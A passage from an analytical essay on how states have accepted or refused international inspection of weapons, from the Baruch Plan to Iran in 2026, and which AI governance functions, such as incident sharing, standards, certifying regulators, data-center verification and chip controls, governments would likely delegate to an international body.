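In early 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. Advisers to the State Department, led by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, concluded that inspectors alone could not stop other countries from building them. The same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or for a bomb, so an inspector at a government's own plant would have to guess what the government meant to do with the uranium. The advisers proposed that an international authority own the world's uranium mines and run the dangerous plants. Any government running such a plant would then be breaking the rules, whatever its plans for the uranium, and inspectors would only have to find the plant.

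Bernard Baruch, a financier chosen by President Truman, presented the plan to the United Nations that June. He added a condition that no country could use its Security Council veto to protect a violator from punishment. The United States would give up its bombs only after the controls were working. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed banning bombs and destroying existing ones before setting up controls. In December the UN's Atomic Energy Commission approved the American version by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Without Soviet support, the plan went no further.

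The Baruch Plan would have given an international authority powers of ownership, production and inspection, which is more control over weapons than governments have ever delegated. During a transition of uncertain length, the United States would have kept its bombs while the Soviet Union had to admit surveyors and inspectors. At the time, American war planners still relied heavily on captured German photographs to find Soviet targets. The Soviet Union would also have lost its veto over punishment in a UN where the United States could usually count on a majority. Stalin might also have refused a plan with better terms, because he had already ordered an urgent programme to build a bomb.

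### Enough to catch a cheat, too little to help an attacker

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that the main obstacle to arms control is what inspectors would learn beyond whether a state is cheating. The usual explanation is fear of secret cheating, but a government can remove that fear by opening its territory to inspection. A workable deal has to reveal enough for one side to catch the other cheating, and little enough that the inspecting side would rather keep the deal than use what it has learned in a war or an arms race.

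The earlier example of two neighbours and a banned weapon shows how these requirements can conflict. If a government values next year's payoff at 0.7 of this year's, it abstains only when its neighbour has at least a 0.43 chance of detecting cheating each year. Suppose the neighbour's satellites provide only a 0.25 chance, so it needs inspectors. Keeping the agreement is worth 3 a year to the neighbour, or 10 in total after discounting. Attacking would be worth 9 without inspections, but inspectors also see bunkers and air defences, which makes an attack more valuable. If each extra 0.10 of detection adds 0.4 to that value, the neighbour prefers to attack once detection passes 0.50, so both sides can accept inspections that bring detection to between 0.43 and 0.50. If each extra 0.10 adds 1 instead, the neighbour prefers to attack once detection passes 0.35, which is below the 0.43 needed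 to deter cheating, so no level of inspection works.

Better satellites could rescue the second deal. If they raised detection to 0.43 by themselves, nobody would have to visit.

In Coe and Vaynman's own model, governments can also bargain over what the inspected side gets in return. If inspections reveal only whether a country is arming, the two sides can always reach a deal, however tempting it is to cheat. The model treats inspections as free, which is a reasonable simplification when the alternative is an arms race.

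The most striking case is Iraq in the 1990s. It had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but went on obstructing inspectors, and senior American officials took this as a sign that it was hiding something. Recordings of Saddam Hussein's meetings show that he and his officials were worried about the regime's security at a time when the United States was trying to have him overthrown. His palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them. The office that had concealed the weapons programmes was also in charge of his personal security. Almost all the visits that Iraq obstructed were to sites that could have been linked to weapons work but also mattered to the regime's security.

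Coe and Vaynman think that enough inspectors could have satisfied the United States, and point out that an American-led search settled the question after the 2003 invasion of Iraq. But that search took place in an occupied country, so its success shows only that it was technically possible.

A government may also fear that inspectors will reveal its weakness. Between the world wars, Britain opposed the inspections that limits on armies and air forces would have required, partly because they would have shown how far its military stocks had run down. The minister in charge of the navy called this the "bareness of the cupboard". France might have stopped believing Britain's promise to defend it if inspectors had revealed the shortage. But spies and newspapers could easily learn that a country was building a large warship, so the naval powers limited these ships by treaty in 1922 and 1930 without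 any inspectors.

Other scholars blame domestic politics for the rarity of arms control. Coe and Vaynman reply that domestic opponents of a treaty are hard to satisfy because the inspections they demand are usually too dangerous for the other side to accept. But their theory is hard to test because researchers have to judge the danger largely from officials' statements, and officials who dislike a treaty have a reason to exaggerate.

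### How the superpowers checked each other

American and Soviet negotiators failed to agree on a missile freeze in 1964 but reached a similar agreement, SALT I, in 1972. By then satellites had become good enough to count missile silos, so neither side had to admit inspectors. The two governments promised not to interfere with each other's satellites and set up a commission of their own officials to discuss complaints.

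In the 1980s the superpowers discussed banning smaller missiles on mobile launchers, which satellites could not reliably track. The United States first proposed inspections at any time and place, then decided it could not accept them itself, because Soviet inspectors might learn about its stealth technology and radar. The two sides agreed to more limited inspections in the INF Treaty of 1987. At one missile factory, for example, a sensor could show whether a departing missile was of a banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. Soviet leaders had meanwhile concluded that their military objected to inspection more to hide incompetence than to protect the country.

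The superpowers relied on their own officials, rather than an international organization, to carry out the inspections, interpret the results and decide how to respond. With only two parties, a central body would have saved little work. Each side had better intelligence than an organization could have offered and preferred to rely on its own inspectors. Involving a third party would also have created another way for secrets to leak.

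The disadvantage was that there was no independent staff to continue the work when relations broke down. Inspections under New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, stopped during the pandemic in 2020. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, argues that the superpowers used arms control to contain challenges to their dominance of world politics as well as to seek strategic stability. This helps explain why they backed international inspectors for other countries while keeping verification of their own weapons to themselves.

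### What nuclear inspectors may do

In principle, an outside inspector can avoid the conflict between transparency and security by reporting only whether a country is complying. Coe and Vaynman note that this works only if both sides trust the inspector to report violations and to keep everything else secret. American spying through UNSCOM showed that such trust can be misplaced.

Countries without nuclear weapons that belong to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty must declare their nuclear material to the IAEA. Its inspectors measure the material, take samples, and install cameras and seals to check that nobody moves it between visits. For years inspectors went mainly to declared sites, and Iraq ran a secret weapons programme alongside the facilities they inspected. The 1991 Gulf War exposed this failure. In 1997 the agency's governing board approved the Additional Protocol, an optional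 agreement that lets inspectors visit undeclared places, usually with 24 hours' notice.

The inspected government can still limit what inspectors see to guard commercial or military secrets, and it can reject individual inspectors. In 2023 Iran barred about a third of the most experienced inspectors working there.

Governments have also kept the power to decide what the inspectors' findings mean and how to respond to them. The Board of Governors, made up of 35 states, judges whether a country has broken its obligations, and only the Security Council can impose sanctions that bind every UN member. In 1992 inspectors found that North Korea's plutonium did not match its account of how much it had produced. The following year the agency asked to inspect two waste sites, and North Korea refused. The Board took the matter to the Security Council, which called on North Korea to cooperate but imposed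 no sanctions. North Korea announced its final withdrawal from the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

Most members can accept these inspections fairly easily because they gain some assurance about their neighbours, and inspectors who visit a civilian reactor learn little about the country's defences.

### Why an inspector has to keep secrets

American satellite photographs of the waste sites had strengthened the case against North Korea. Sharing such evidence is risky because the accused government may work out how its accuser obtained it. *The Disclosure Dilemma* (Carnegie and Carson 2019) argues that this risk often keeps states from revealing violations they know about. An organization can help if it is able to analyse intelligence and act on it without releasing it widely.

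The problem extends beyond nuclear weapons. Carnegie and Carson's *Secrets in Global Governance* (2020) opens with war crimes in the former Yugoslavia, where finding mass graves and proving who had given orders often required help from national intelligence agencies.

For the nuclear study, Carnegie and Carson collected data on intelligence disclosures and examined all known cases of nuclear proliferation. They found that states shared more intelligence with the IAEA once the agency could better protect it, and that the number of undeclared nuclear facilities fell. The agency gained other powers in the 1990s, including those under the Additional Protocol, so it is hard to know how much of the fall was due to better protection of intelligence.

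Secrecy also gives the states that supply intelligence some influence over where the agency looks. In 2018 Israel announced that it had taken part of Iran's nuclear archive, and it later named a warehouse near Tehran as a secret nuclear site. Inspectors took samples there in 2019 and found traces of uranium that Iran could not credibly explain. Even so, from Iran's point of view, the inspectors were following directions from an enemy.

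An inspectorate working among rival states has to protect the sources of the intelligence it receives, or governments will not share any. It also has to keep what its inspectors see from the inspected country's enemies, or that country will not open its sites.

### Iran after the strikes

Under its 2015 agreement with six major powers, Iran accepted close monitoring of its reactors and centrifuge plants but not of the military bases where it had reportedly tested explosives for a bomb. Coe and Vaynman's explanation is that inspectors might have learned things at the bases that could have helped the United States choose targets. The United States left the agreement in 2018 although Iran was complying (Arms Control Association, *Assessing the Islamabad MOU and the U.S.-Iran Nuclear Negotiations*, 2026). Even good inspections of Iran could not make the United States keep its own promises.

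On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board declared that Iran had breached its obligations. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States later joined in bombing Iran's nuclear sites. Iran has kept inspectors out of the bombed sites ever since. Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (2026) reports that in the quarter before the Board's November 2026 meeting, inspectors visited only the undamaged Bushehr power station.

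The agency has estimated Iran's stock at 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60%, a short step from weapons grade. That could be enough for as many as ten bombs after further enrichment. Inspectors should normally verify such material every month, but they had not been able to for almost a year and a half. They also did not know the exact location of a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, which they had been due to visit on the day the first strikes began.

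Iran told the IAEA that it could not discuss inspections while the American president was threatening its nuclear sites, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). It also objected to an American reward of up to $20 million for information about its programme, and asked the agency to keep what it knew confidential. Iran's ambassador to the agency, Reza Najafi, argued that blaming Iran for the disruption meant blaming the victim, according to Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026). The United States, Britain, France and Germany replied that no technical obstacle prevented the inspectors from returning.

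Coe and Vaynman's theory predicts Iran's argument, but a government hiding uranium might make the same one. The Iraqi case is a reason not to treat refusal as proof of a weapons programme. Iran's situation is different because inspectors had seen and measured the uranium before the war. Even a completely trustworthy inspectorate could not remove Iran's fear, because it reports to a Board on which the United States sits.

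In June 2026 the United States and Iran agreed on a memorandum to end a second war, which had begun that February. The text, reproduced in AFP's *US releases text of US-Iran memorandum of understanding* (2026), offered the IAEA a limited role. The two governments kept the political decision about what to do with the enriched uranium and left the agency to confirm that Iran carried it out. At a minimum, Iran would dilute the uranium on site to a lower level of enrichment under the agency's supervision.

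Even that task needed other governments' consent. The agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, said he would have to ask his Board for permission, according to Yonhap's *IAEA chief highlights verification role in potential US-Iran nuclear deal* (2026). The United States also promised to end the Board's and the Security Council's resolutions against Iran as part of a final deal, although it could not repeal them alone.

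The agency never got to begin this work. Fighting resumed within a month (Krauss, *What remains of the Iran deal as fighting rages*, 2026). On 12 November President Trump said the United States did not need a deal. The next day the agency reported regular vehicle traffic outside the tunnels at Isfahan where Iran probably keeps the uranium (Arms Control Association, *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks*, 2026).

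### Chemical weapons and the limits of access

The five recognized nuclear powers avoided compulsory nuclear inspections, but all of them accepted inspectors from the Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention declared more than 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons. They finished destroying these stocks in July 2023, and OPCW inspectors verified the destruction.

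Several things made this easier than nuclear inspection. The United States and the Soviet Union had already agreed in 1990 to stop producing chemical weapons and to destroy most of their stocks. The convention bans all chemical weapons, so its members have no permitted ones whose designs they need to protect. Chemical companies did have secrets to protect, but they helped work out inspection rules they could accept.

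Any member can also demand a "challenge inspection" almost anywhere in another member's territory. The accused government cannot refuse, and the executive council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters majority. However, the government can take up to 108 hours after the inspectors arrive to let them into the site, and it can cover equipment and shut down computers. No member requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years. One possible reason is that a government would have to reveal some of its intelligence to justify the request, which is the difficulty Carnegie and Carson describe.

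The United States kept further protections. A 1998 law lets the president refuse an inspection that might threaten national security and bars inspectors from sending samples abroad for analysis. Governments also keep the power to punish. The members can suspend a violator's rights, but they must refer grave cases to the UN.

The OPCW's staff have gained one important power since then. In 2017 Russia used its Security Council veto to end an investigation into who had carried out chemical attacks in Syria. The next year OPCW members voted 82 to 24 to let the staff identify those responsible. Russia opposed this but had no veto in the OPCW, so pooled decision-making made the delegation possible. An international inspectorate also has to protect itself from its own members. Two months before the vote, Dutch authorities had caught four Russian intelligence officers with hacking equipment next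 to the OPCW's headquarters.

### Why biological inspections failed

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 also bans a whole class of weapons, but its members did not create an inspectorate. A government that suspects another of violating the convention can complain to the Security Council, where the accused may have a veto. The Soviet Union joined the convention and then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme, which employed tens of thousands of people.

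In 1995 members of the Biological Weapons Convention began negotiating a protocol that would have created an organization to collect declarations, visit laboratories and investigate suspected violations. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, and the talks collapsed. Five years later, members agreed on a support unit with a staff of three to help with meetings and paperwork.

American officials complained that the inspections would miss violations while exposing drug companies' secrets and American research on defences against biological attack. A laboratory can use the same equipment to make vaccines or weapons, and it can quickly destroy a small quantity of germs before inspectors arrive. That September *The New York Times* revealed some of the defensive research, including a secret CIA project to build and test a copy of a Soviet germ bomb.

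This resembles the numerical case in which no level of inspection works. But several European governments with their own drug industries and defensive programmes were willing to accept the draft. The George W. Bush administration was also sceptical of arms control treaties in general, so American politics probably contributed to the failure.

### When rivals accept an inspector

These cases differ in how many states took part, whether the rules treated them equally, and how easily governments could hide other secrets.

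| Case | Parties | Same rules for all? | Could governments protect other secrets? | International inspectors? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan | Potentially all states, but success depended on two | Not during the transition | No | Rejected |
| American–Soviet missile treaties | Two | Yes | Yes, with satellites or limited visits | None |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | Almost all states | No, five are exempt | Usually, at civilian plants | Yes |
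| Chemical Weapons Convention | Almost all states | Yes | Mostly | Yes |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Almost all states | Yes | Not in the American view | Rejected |

Whether governments accept inspections seems to depend mostly on whether they can protect their other secrets. They accepted them in the INF Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention, where a visit could check a narrow fact. They refused when the same visit would also have exposed a leader's security, a biodefence laboratory or possible targets. Their decision depends on how dangerous they think the exposure would be, and the Soviet reversal before the INF Treaty shows that new leaders can judge this differently.

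The number of parties has more influence on who inspects. The two superpowers used no organization, while the nuclear and chemical treaties, which have many members, each rely on one, as Dai's argument would suggest. Argentina and Brazil are an exception. Both had pursued sensitive nuclear programmes, and in 1991 they created a joint agency that sends Brazilian inspectors to Argentine plants and Argentine inspectors to Brazilian ones. They also accepted IAEA inspections, partly because other countries wanted assurance too.

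Inequality between states can make an international inspectorate easier or harder to create. Powerful states readily support one that mainly inspects others, and weaker states may accept it if they get something in return, such as help with civilian nuclear power. But a weaker state has good reason to refuse if it thinks a stronger one may use what inspectors learn to attack it. Iraq admitted inspectors in 1991 only after losing a war, and even then obstructed them at the sites where Saddam Hussein felt most exposed.

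## Which AI governance functions the theories predict states would hand over

Much of what an international body could do about AI would demand less of governments than inspections of their military sites, which are among the hardest demands for them to accept. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) lists eight possible functions. Four concern science and technology: safety research, building consensus on opportunities and risks, developing frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time) and distributing access to it. The other four concern rules: setting standards, helping countries carry them out, monitoring compliance and controlling inputs such as chips.

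Snidal, whose work with Abbott explained organizations by centralization and independence, wrote the paper with researchers at Google DeepMind and OpenAI. It groups the functions under four possible institutions and assesses whether each could work. The list is still useful, although the paper does not predict which functions governments would give up, and research on verifying AI agreements has advanced well beyond it since 2023. Aviation and nuclear power suggest a ninth function, sharing reports on accidents and near misses.

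### Five questions

The theories of delegation lead to five questions about any of these functions:

- How much work or money would a central body save?
- Would people trust the result more if a neutral party produced it?
- What secrets or freedom of action would governments give up?
- How far apart are the members' aims?
- Can governments check what the staff do?

The last question matters because a grant of authority is conditional only if someone can tell whether the agent has met the conditions. Rost (2026) argues in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that delegation to central banks, courts and international organizations works because those who delegate can monitor the agent, assess its performance and take the authority back.

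The ratings in the table are inferences from the theories and the record of other organizations, not findings of Ho and colleagues. Several could reasonably be a step higher or lower. Adding them up would be misleading, because a government may refuse to delegate a function for a single reason, even if delegating it would save a lot of money.

| Function | Saving | Value of a neutral | Loss to states | Gap in aims | Can states check the work? | Prediction |
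|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus on risks | High | High | Low | Medium | Yes | Delegated early, under government supervision |
| Supporting implementation | High for small states | Medium | Low | Low | Yes | Delegated early |
| Sharing incident reports | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Partly | Delegated early for civilian accidents |
| Setting standards | High | Medium | Medium | Low on measurement, high on limits | Yes | Staff draft, governments decide |
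| Safety research | Medium | Low | Low for methods, high for model access | Low | Mostly | Shared methods and funds, no central laboratory holding frontier models |
| Distributing access | Medium | High | Low for older models, high for the newest | Medium | Partly | Delegated for training and older models |
| Monitoring by certifying regulators | High | High | Medium | Medium | Yes | Possible for civilian AI |
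| Monitoring by inspecting data centers | High among many states, low between two | High | Very high | High | Partly | Narrow, and only after better technology |
| Controlling inputs | Low | Medium | High | High | Partly | Kept by governments, with informal coordination |
| Developing frontier AI | High | Medium | Very high for the leaders | High | Partly | Kept by the leaders, possible among other states |

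The ratings broadly support the simple expectation that states would delegate information, technical standards and assistance early, allow only narrow monitoring, and keep licensing, chip control, enforcement and frontier development. But states often delegate only part of a function, because they can hand over the harmless part and keep the rest.

### Information and assistance

Building consensus on risks fits the argument from need well, because governments do not know what the next AI systems will be able to do and could share the cost of finding out. A neutral panel would also be more credible than the United States or China, since each has reasons to play up the dangers of the other's models. Governments would reveal few secrets if the panel worked from published research.

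However, there may not be enough of that research. Ho and colleagues compare an AI panel with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose assessment drew on 14,000 papers and the work of 234 scientists from 66 states. In 2023 they found relatively little research on the risks of advanced AI. A panel with less evidence depends more on its members' judgement, so governments will care more about who the members are. Governments will probably also want to approve the panel's summaries, as they do with the IPCC's.

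Barnett and Finnemore's account and principal-agent theory both predict delegation, but they disagree about how much control governments will keep. Barnett and Finnemore's account suggests that officials who define what counts as an AI risk will shape what governments later ask an organization to do about it, which implies that governments will give away more than they intended. Principal-agent theory suggests that governments will anticipate this and keep control of the organization's agenda.

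Pooling incident reports could help countries recognize rare AI failures much sooner. Suppose ten countries each see three cases a year of the same failure, and engineers need 20 cases to recognize the pattern. A country working alone would need almost seven years to collect enough cases, but all ten together would need eight months.

Each government still has a reason to withhold its own reports while reading everyone else's. A report can embarrass a company or reveal a weakness that attackers could use, and outsiders will rarely know that a government has withheld one. The same problem arose with nuclear power when the Soviet Union at first kept quiet about the Chernobyl explosion of April 1986, which spread radioactive material across Europe. Five months later, governments adopted a convention that requires early notice, through the IAEA, of accidents that could affect other countries,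 but reporting nuclear weapons accidents remained voluntary. An AI agreement would probably also start by covering civilian accidents but not military ones.

Helping countries carry out standards should be the easiest function to delegate. After an audit of Kyrgyzstan's aviation oversight in 2016, the International Civil Aviation Organization sent staff to the country, and experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States trained its officials. Small countries could get similar help in setting up an AI regulator. The United States and China do not need this help, but they would benefit if fewer countries had weak rules. A lack of money is a more likely obstacle than concerns about sovereignty. If donors behave as they have at the World Health Organization, they will earmark their contributions and leave the organization's staff little control over priorities.

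### Standards, research and access

Standards for AI involve two kinds of choice. Agreeing on how to measure whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon is like agreeing on a railway gauge, since companies and regulators gain from using the same test. Agreeing on which test result should keep a model off the market is harder because it limits what companies may sell. An international organization's staff could draft both kinds of standard, but governments will want to set the limits themselves.

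Even a common test favors the country whose methods become the world standard, because that country does not have to adapt. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) treats technical standards as one area of rivalry between the United States and China. It argues that the United States should concentrate on domestic governance, and that private bodies work across borders more easily than governments do. If it is right about private bodies, countries might adopt common standards without delegating anything to an international organization.

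Gruber's argument also predicts common standards, but for a different reason. A government with a large market could set its own rules, and others would follow to keep access to that market. A shared standard alone would therefore not show whether need or power had produced it.

Governments would save less by sharing a single site for AI safety research than they do by sharing CERN for particle physics, because research teams in different countries can study AI safety separately and exchange results. Ho and colleagues also worry that a central project would draw researchers away from the companies where they can do most to make new systems safe.

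In AI safety research, states are much more likely to agree to shared tests and research grants than to an international laboratory with copies of the newest models. Scientists can develop many tests by sending a model questions and reading its answers. To study how the model works internally, they need its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Companies and their governments guard the weights closely because anyone who copies them can run the model.

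Providing access raises the same concern more sharply, because its purpose is to distribute technology. Poorer countries might prefer a neutral supplier to depending on the United States or China. But *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) concludes that a state sharing chips or knowledge must be willing to tolerate the risk of misuse, since the recipient can't fully prove that it will use them as promised. An organization could reduce the risk by letting people use a model over the internet without giving them its weights, though the country hosting the model could then cut them off. Training, computing time and older models are the safest things to share. Governments might offer more to states that accept monitoring, much as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty offers help with civilian nuclear power.

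### Certifying regulators

The theories conflict most over monitoring, because the case for a neutral checker is strong but the potential loss of secrets is large. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes to limit that loss by having an international organization certify countries instead of companies.

The organization would write minimum standards with national regulators and industry. Its auditors would check whether each country had put the standards into law and could enforce them. National regulators would do the work that exposes company secrets. They would license companies, large training runs and data centers above a certain size (the paper suggests about 1,000 high-end chips). Certified countries could refuse to buy AI products from uncertified ones or to sell them chips. The organization could also require its members to pass such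 restrictions to be certified, so that enforcement would be automatic unless a government took steps to avoid it.

Aviation already works much like this. ICAO audits how well each country oversees its airlines, and the US Federal Aviation Administration can bar a country's airlines if that oversight falls short. China recognizes foreign flight crew licences only if they meet ICAO standards. Like the judge in the model of medieval trade, ICAO keeps a record that others use to decide whom to deal with, and it leaves any punishment to them.

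Certification does well on most of the five questions. National regulators act as what Trager and colleagues call a "firewall" between companies and the international staff. Small countries that cannot afford an expert regulator could ask the organization to monitor their companies for them. Governments can also read the audits and compare them with what they know about one another.

The record of similar schemes is encouraging but hard to interpret. Trager and colleagues report that in 2022, 76% of countries complied with the recommendations of the Financial Action Task Force, which fights money laundering, up from 36% in 2012. That figure measures countries' adoption of the rules, not how much money criminals still launder. They also note that civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019 despite far more passengers, but better aircraft would have reduced accidents anyway.

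The main weakness of certification is that it relies on governments to police companies honestly. It suits a country that wants safe AI but lacks a good regulator. It is much less useful if a government protects its leading company or is secretly building a prohibited system itself. Hans Blix, when he ran the IAEA, compared its inspections to an elevator company's and said a sign stating that the owner of the house had done the inspection might be less credible.

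Trager and colleagues leave military AI to be dealt with separately, so the certification they propose could reduce accidents and misuse without doing much about an arms race. The threat to cut off trade is also weakest against the countries that matter most, the United States and China. Other states could live without AI products from a small country, but few could easily give up both American and Chinese ones, and customs officers can't stop software at a border. Power-based theories would therefore predict strict certification for most countries and lenient treatment for these two.

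### Inspecting data centers

An inspectorate could check the large countries too, if they let it in. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide its job into checking that governments have reported their large AI projects truthfully and checking that they have not hidden others. They describe six sources of evidence:

- security features inside AI chips
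- devices that read the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure things such as power use
- whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

Whistleblower programmes and interviews need little new technology, but they depend on people being willing to talk or unable to lie convincingly. Hardware-based methods could reveal more, but Baker and colleagues expect that cheaters could get around them until engineers have solved a long list of problems. Harack and colleagues similarly judge that governments could not verify rules on data center computing today but could after five years of serious effort. They think rules on AI-enabled weapons would remain hard to verify even then.

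Part of that effort would go into letting inspectors check a fact without seeing the data behind it. *AI Verification* (Harack 2026) describes a demonstration by the non-profit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic. Each party could examine the code for a test, which then ran on their private data without revealing the data to the others. But Harack warns that the United States or China might be able to break into the commercial technology behind such tests, so governments could not trust it with state secrets.

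For more sensitive work, he suggests a neutral data center that both sides control. Suppose China wants to prove to the United States that it has not trained a prohibited model. Its computers would create a digital seal for each computation as it ran, without revealing the contents. China would later bring the data to the neutral center, where the seals would show whether the data was original. A program that both sides had inspected would then test the data and release only the result. The United States could also keep parts of its test secret so China could not prepare a model to pass it.

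This is close to what Coe and Vaynman's theory requires, because the inspecting side would learn whether the other was complying and little else. Nobody has yet built such a system that could resist a great power.

It also would not find computers that a government never declared. Suppose inspectors have a 0.90 chance of detecting a violation at a declared data center but only a 0.25 chance at a hidden one. A government that wants to cheat will use the hidden one because it is less likely to be caught there, so cooperation is as fragile as it was under weak monitoring in the earlier weapons example. Raising the chance of detection at declared sites to 0.99 would not change this, and only better detection at hidden sites would help.

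Finding hidden sites becomes harder as dangerous systems need fewer chips. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compare eight proposals for international AI agreements and conclude that detection would be the first part to fail. Satellites can reliably spot data centers that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 high-end chips, but may miss smaller ones. Using public sources and looking only for large facilities, the research group Epoch AI located facilities holding 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. It could trace 15.7 million of the chips to the companies that owned them, but this does not show where the chips are.

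Intelligence agencies are better placed to fill this gap than an international secretariat, and governments are unlikely to hand over their agencies' work. Even *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a strict draft treaty, would have the United States and China each run an independent verification effort and keep using their own satellites.

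The cost of monitoring could also limit how long an agreement lasts. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in frontier development by two countries, one of them six months behind. Both keep adding chips, so the longer the pause lasts, the faster a country that secretly resumed work could advance, and the less time the other would have to respond. The country behind would need 12 months to catch up at the start of the pause, but less than six after two years. Deterring it from resuming work therefore takes more and more monitoring, until the cost exceeds what one of the countries gains from the pause.

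With Gan's illustrative figures, this happens after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the pause to 31.8 months, and doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. The model leaves out the security risk of letting inspectors in, which would probably shorten these periods.

AI is also hard to inspect because its civilian and military uses are so similar. Vaynman and Volpe's *Dual Use Deception* (2023) argues that arms control is harder when outsiders cannot easily distinguish a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and when the technology is used throughout both the armed forces and the wider economy. The same data center can train a medical model and a targeting system. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) therefore recommends building AI data centers away from sensitive military sites. *Domestic frontier AI regulation,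 an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) would limit trial inspections to the largest clusters and design the inspections to protect trade secrets.

If states accept inspections at all, they will probably start with a few very large civilian sites and a short list of questions. The United States and China would probably inspect each other directly, as the United States and the Soviet Union did. An international organization becomes more useful if dozens of other countries also want to know whether the two are complying, or have to admit inspectors themselves.

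### Chips, licences and frontier models

Controlling the supply of chips is much easier than finding hidden ones. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines needed to print the most advanced chips, Taiwan's TSMC manufactures almost all of those chips, and just three companies make the high-speed memory they use. A few governments can therefore control the supply by talking to one another, so a large organization would save them little effort. These governments also use export controls to slow particular rivals, which they could not expect a neutral official to do for them. The most likely arrangement is an informal forum like the Missile Technology Control Regime.

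Trager and colleagues suggest that an international body could keep a register of who owns AI chips and where the chips are. Governments could give it that job and still decide for themselves who may buy chips. But every member would learn from the register how much computing power the others had, so they would probably want to agree on limits first.

Licences and penalties are harder to delegate because they decide what a company or government may do. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2020) concludes that AI's effects across borders call for an organization with binding powers to make and enforce rules and settle disputes, but that states will probably be reluctant at first to delegate such decisions. None of the secretariats in the organizations that Hooghe and Marks studied had the final say on policy, which supports the prediction that states will be reluctant.

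The theories conflict most over the development of frontier AI. A joint project would share an enormous cost and could end a dangerous race, so the argument from need is strong. Harack and colleagues judge that governments could verify a pooled project today, because members can see what a shared institution does with their money. The main obstacle is therefore that a leading country would have to give up its lead, as the United States would have done under the Baruch Plan. Mearsheimer would expect it to refuse even if everyone became richer.

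That objection applies less to countries without a lead to lose. A group of middle powers might build a model together for the same reason that European countries built CERN. They would still have to get chips from an industry that a few governments can control, and they could disagree about military use. But the prediction that states will keep frontier development to themselves is much more likely to hold for the United States and China than for other countries.

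### Why an AI secretariat would be hard to run and control

Even a modest organization would have trouble hiring. Trager and colleagues note that a few private organizations hold much of the expertise needed to write standards. A secretariat would have to compete with those companies for staff, and many of its hires would have worked for them or might hope to later. Even honest staff may share the companies' view of which risks matter. Member governments with few experts of their own would struggle to notice this, and Rost expects delegation to fail under that condition.

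The staff would also need access to companies' models. According to tomsmilton's *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification*, Britain's AI Security Institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive Anthropic's Mythos model for safety testing. If companies grant access voluntarily, they may withhold the next model from an evaluator who publishes a harsh report. Lall found that secretariats resisted government interference with help from outside allies that shared their goals, but an AI secretariat would be relying on the companies it was supposed to check.

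A law could force companies to cooperate. The secretariat would then depend on the government that passed the law, which for many leading models would be the United States, so other members might reasonably doubt that its reports were neutral.

The United States and China would be the hardest members to satisfy. The established nuclear powers want to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons, so it is easier for them to support the IAEA. Trager and colleagues expect the interests of the major powers to diverge more over AI. Some governments might use a monitoring body to learn about a rival's best companies, as American intelligence officers used UNSCOM to spy on Iraq. The paper suggests reserving board seats for the countries with the most advanced AI industries, as the IAEA does for nuclear technology. That would give those countries a reason to join, but also more chances to block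 decisions.

Rules for AI also go out of date quickly. Suppose a standard covers any model trained with more than 10²⁴ calculations, and better methods reduce the number needed for a given ability by two-thirds every year. After two years, a model just below the limit could do what once required nine times as many calculations, and the standard would not cover it. To choose a better limit, the staff would need to know how efficient the newest methods are, which companies want to keep secret.

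Governments could let the staff update the number, but that discretion would affect which companies need a licence. The International Maritime Organization uses a compromise for many technical rules, in which an amendment takes effect on a set date unless enough governments object. This is faster than waiting for every government to ratify a change, and governments can still block one. It would still be too slow if talks took two years before the amendment was sent to governments.

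The earlier quarantine model roughly shows how these problems combine. A government that acted alone lost 4, oversight added 0.5 to each government's loss under delegation, and the staff aimed halfway between the two governments' preferred policies. Both governments gain by delegating if those policies are less than about 3.74 apart. If the staff correct only half of each error, because they lack expertise or act too slowly, that distance falls to about 3.16. If they correct none, delegation makes both governments worse off even when they want the same policy. Rival governments therefore need a more capable secretariat than friendly ones do, but their rivalry makes it harder to give the staff the people and information they need.

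### What would change the predictions

A severe accident that crossed borders would make the need for cooperation much harder to ignore. Baker and colleagues cite the Cuban missile crisis and the attacks of 11 September 2001 as shocks that moved even rivals to cooperate fairly quickly. But neither shock immediately led states to give much new authority to an international staff. In 1963 the superpowers set up a direct line between Moscow and Washington and agreed to a partial nuclear test ban, with each side checking the other's compliance itself. In 2001 the Security Council, a committee of states, ordered every country to act against the financing of terrorism.

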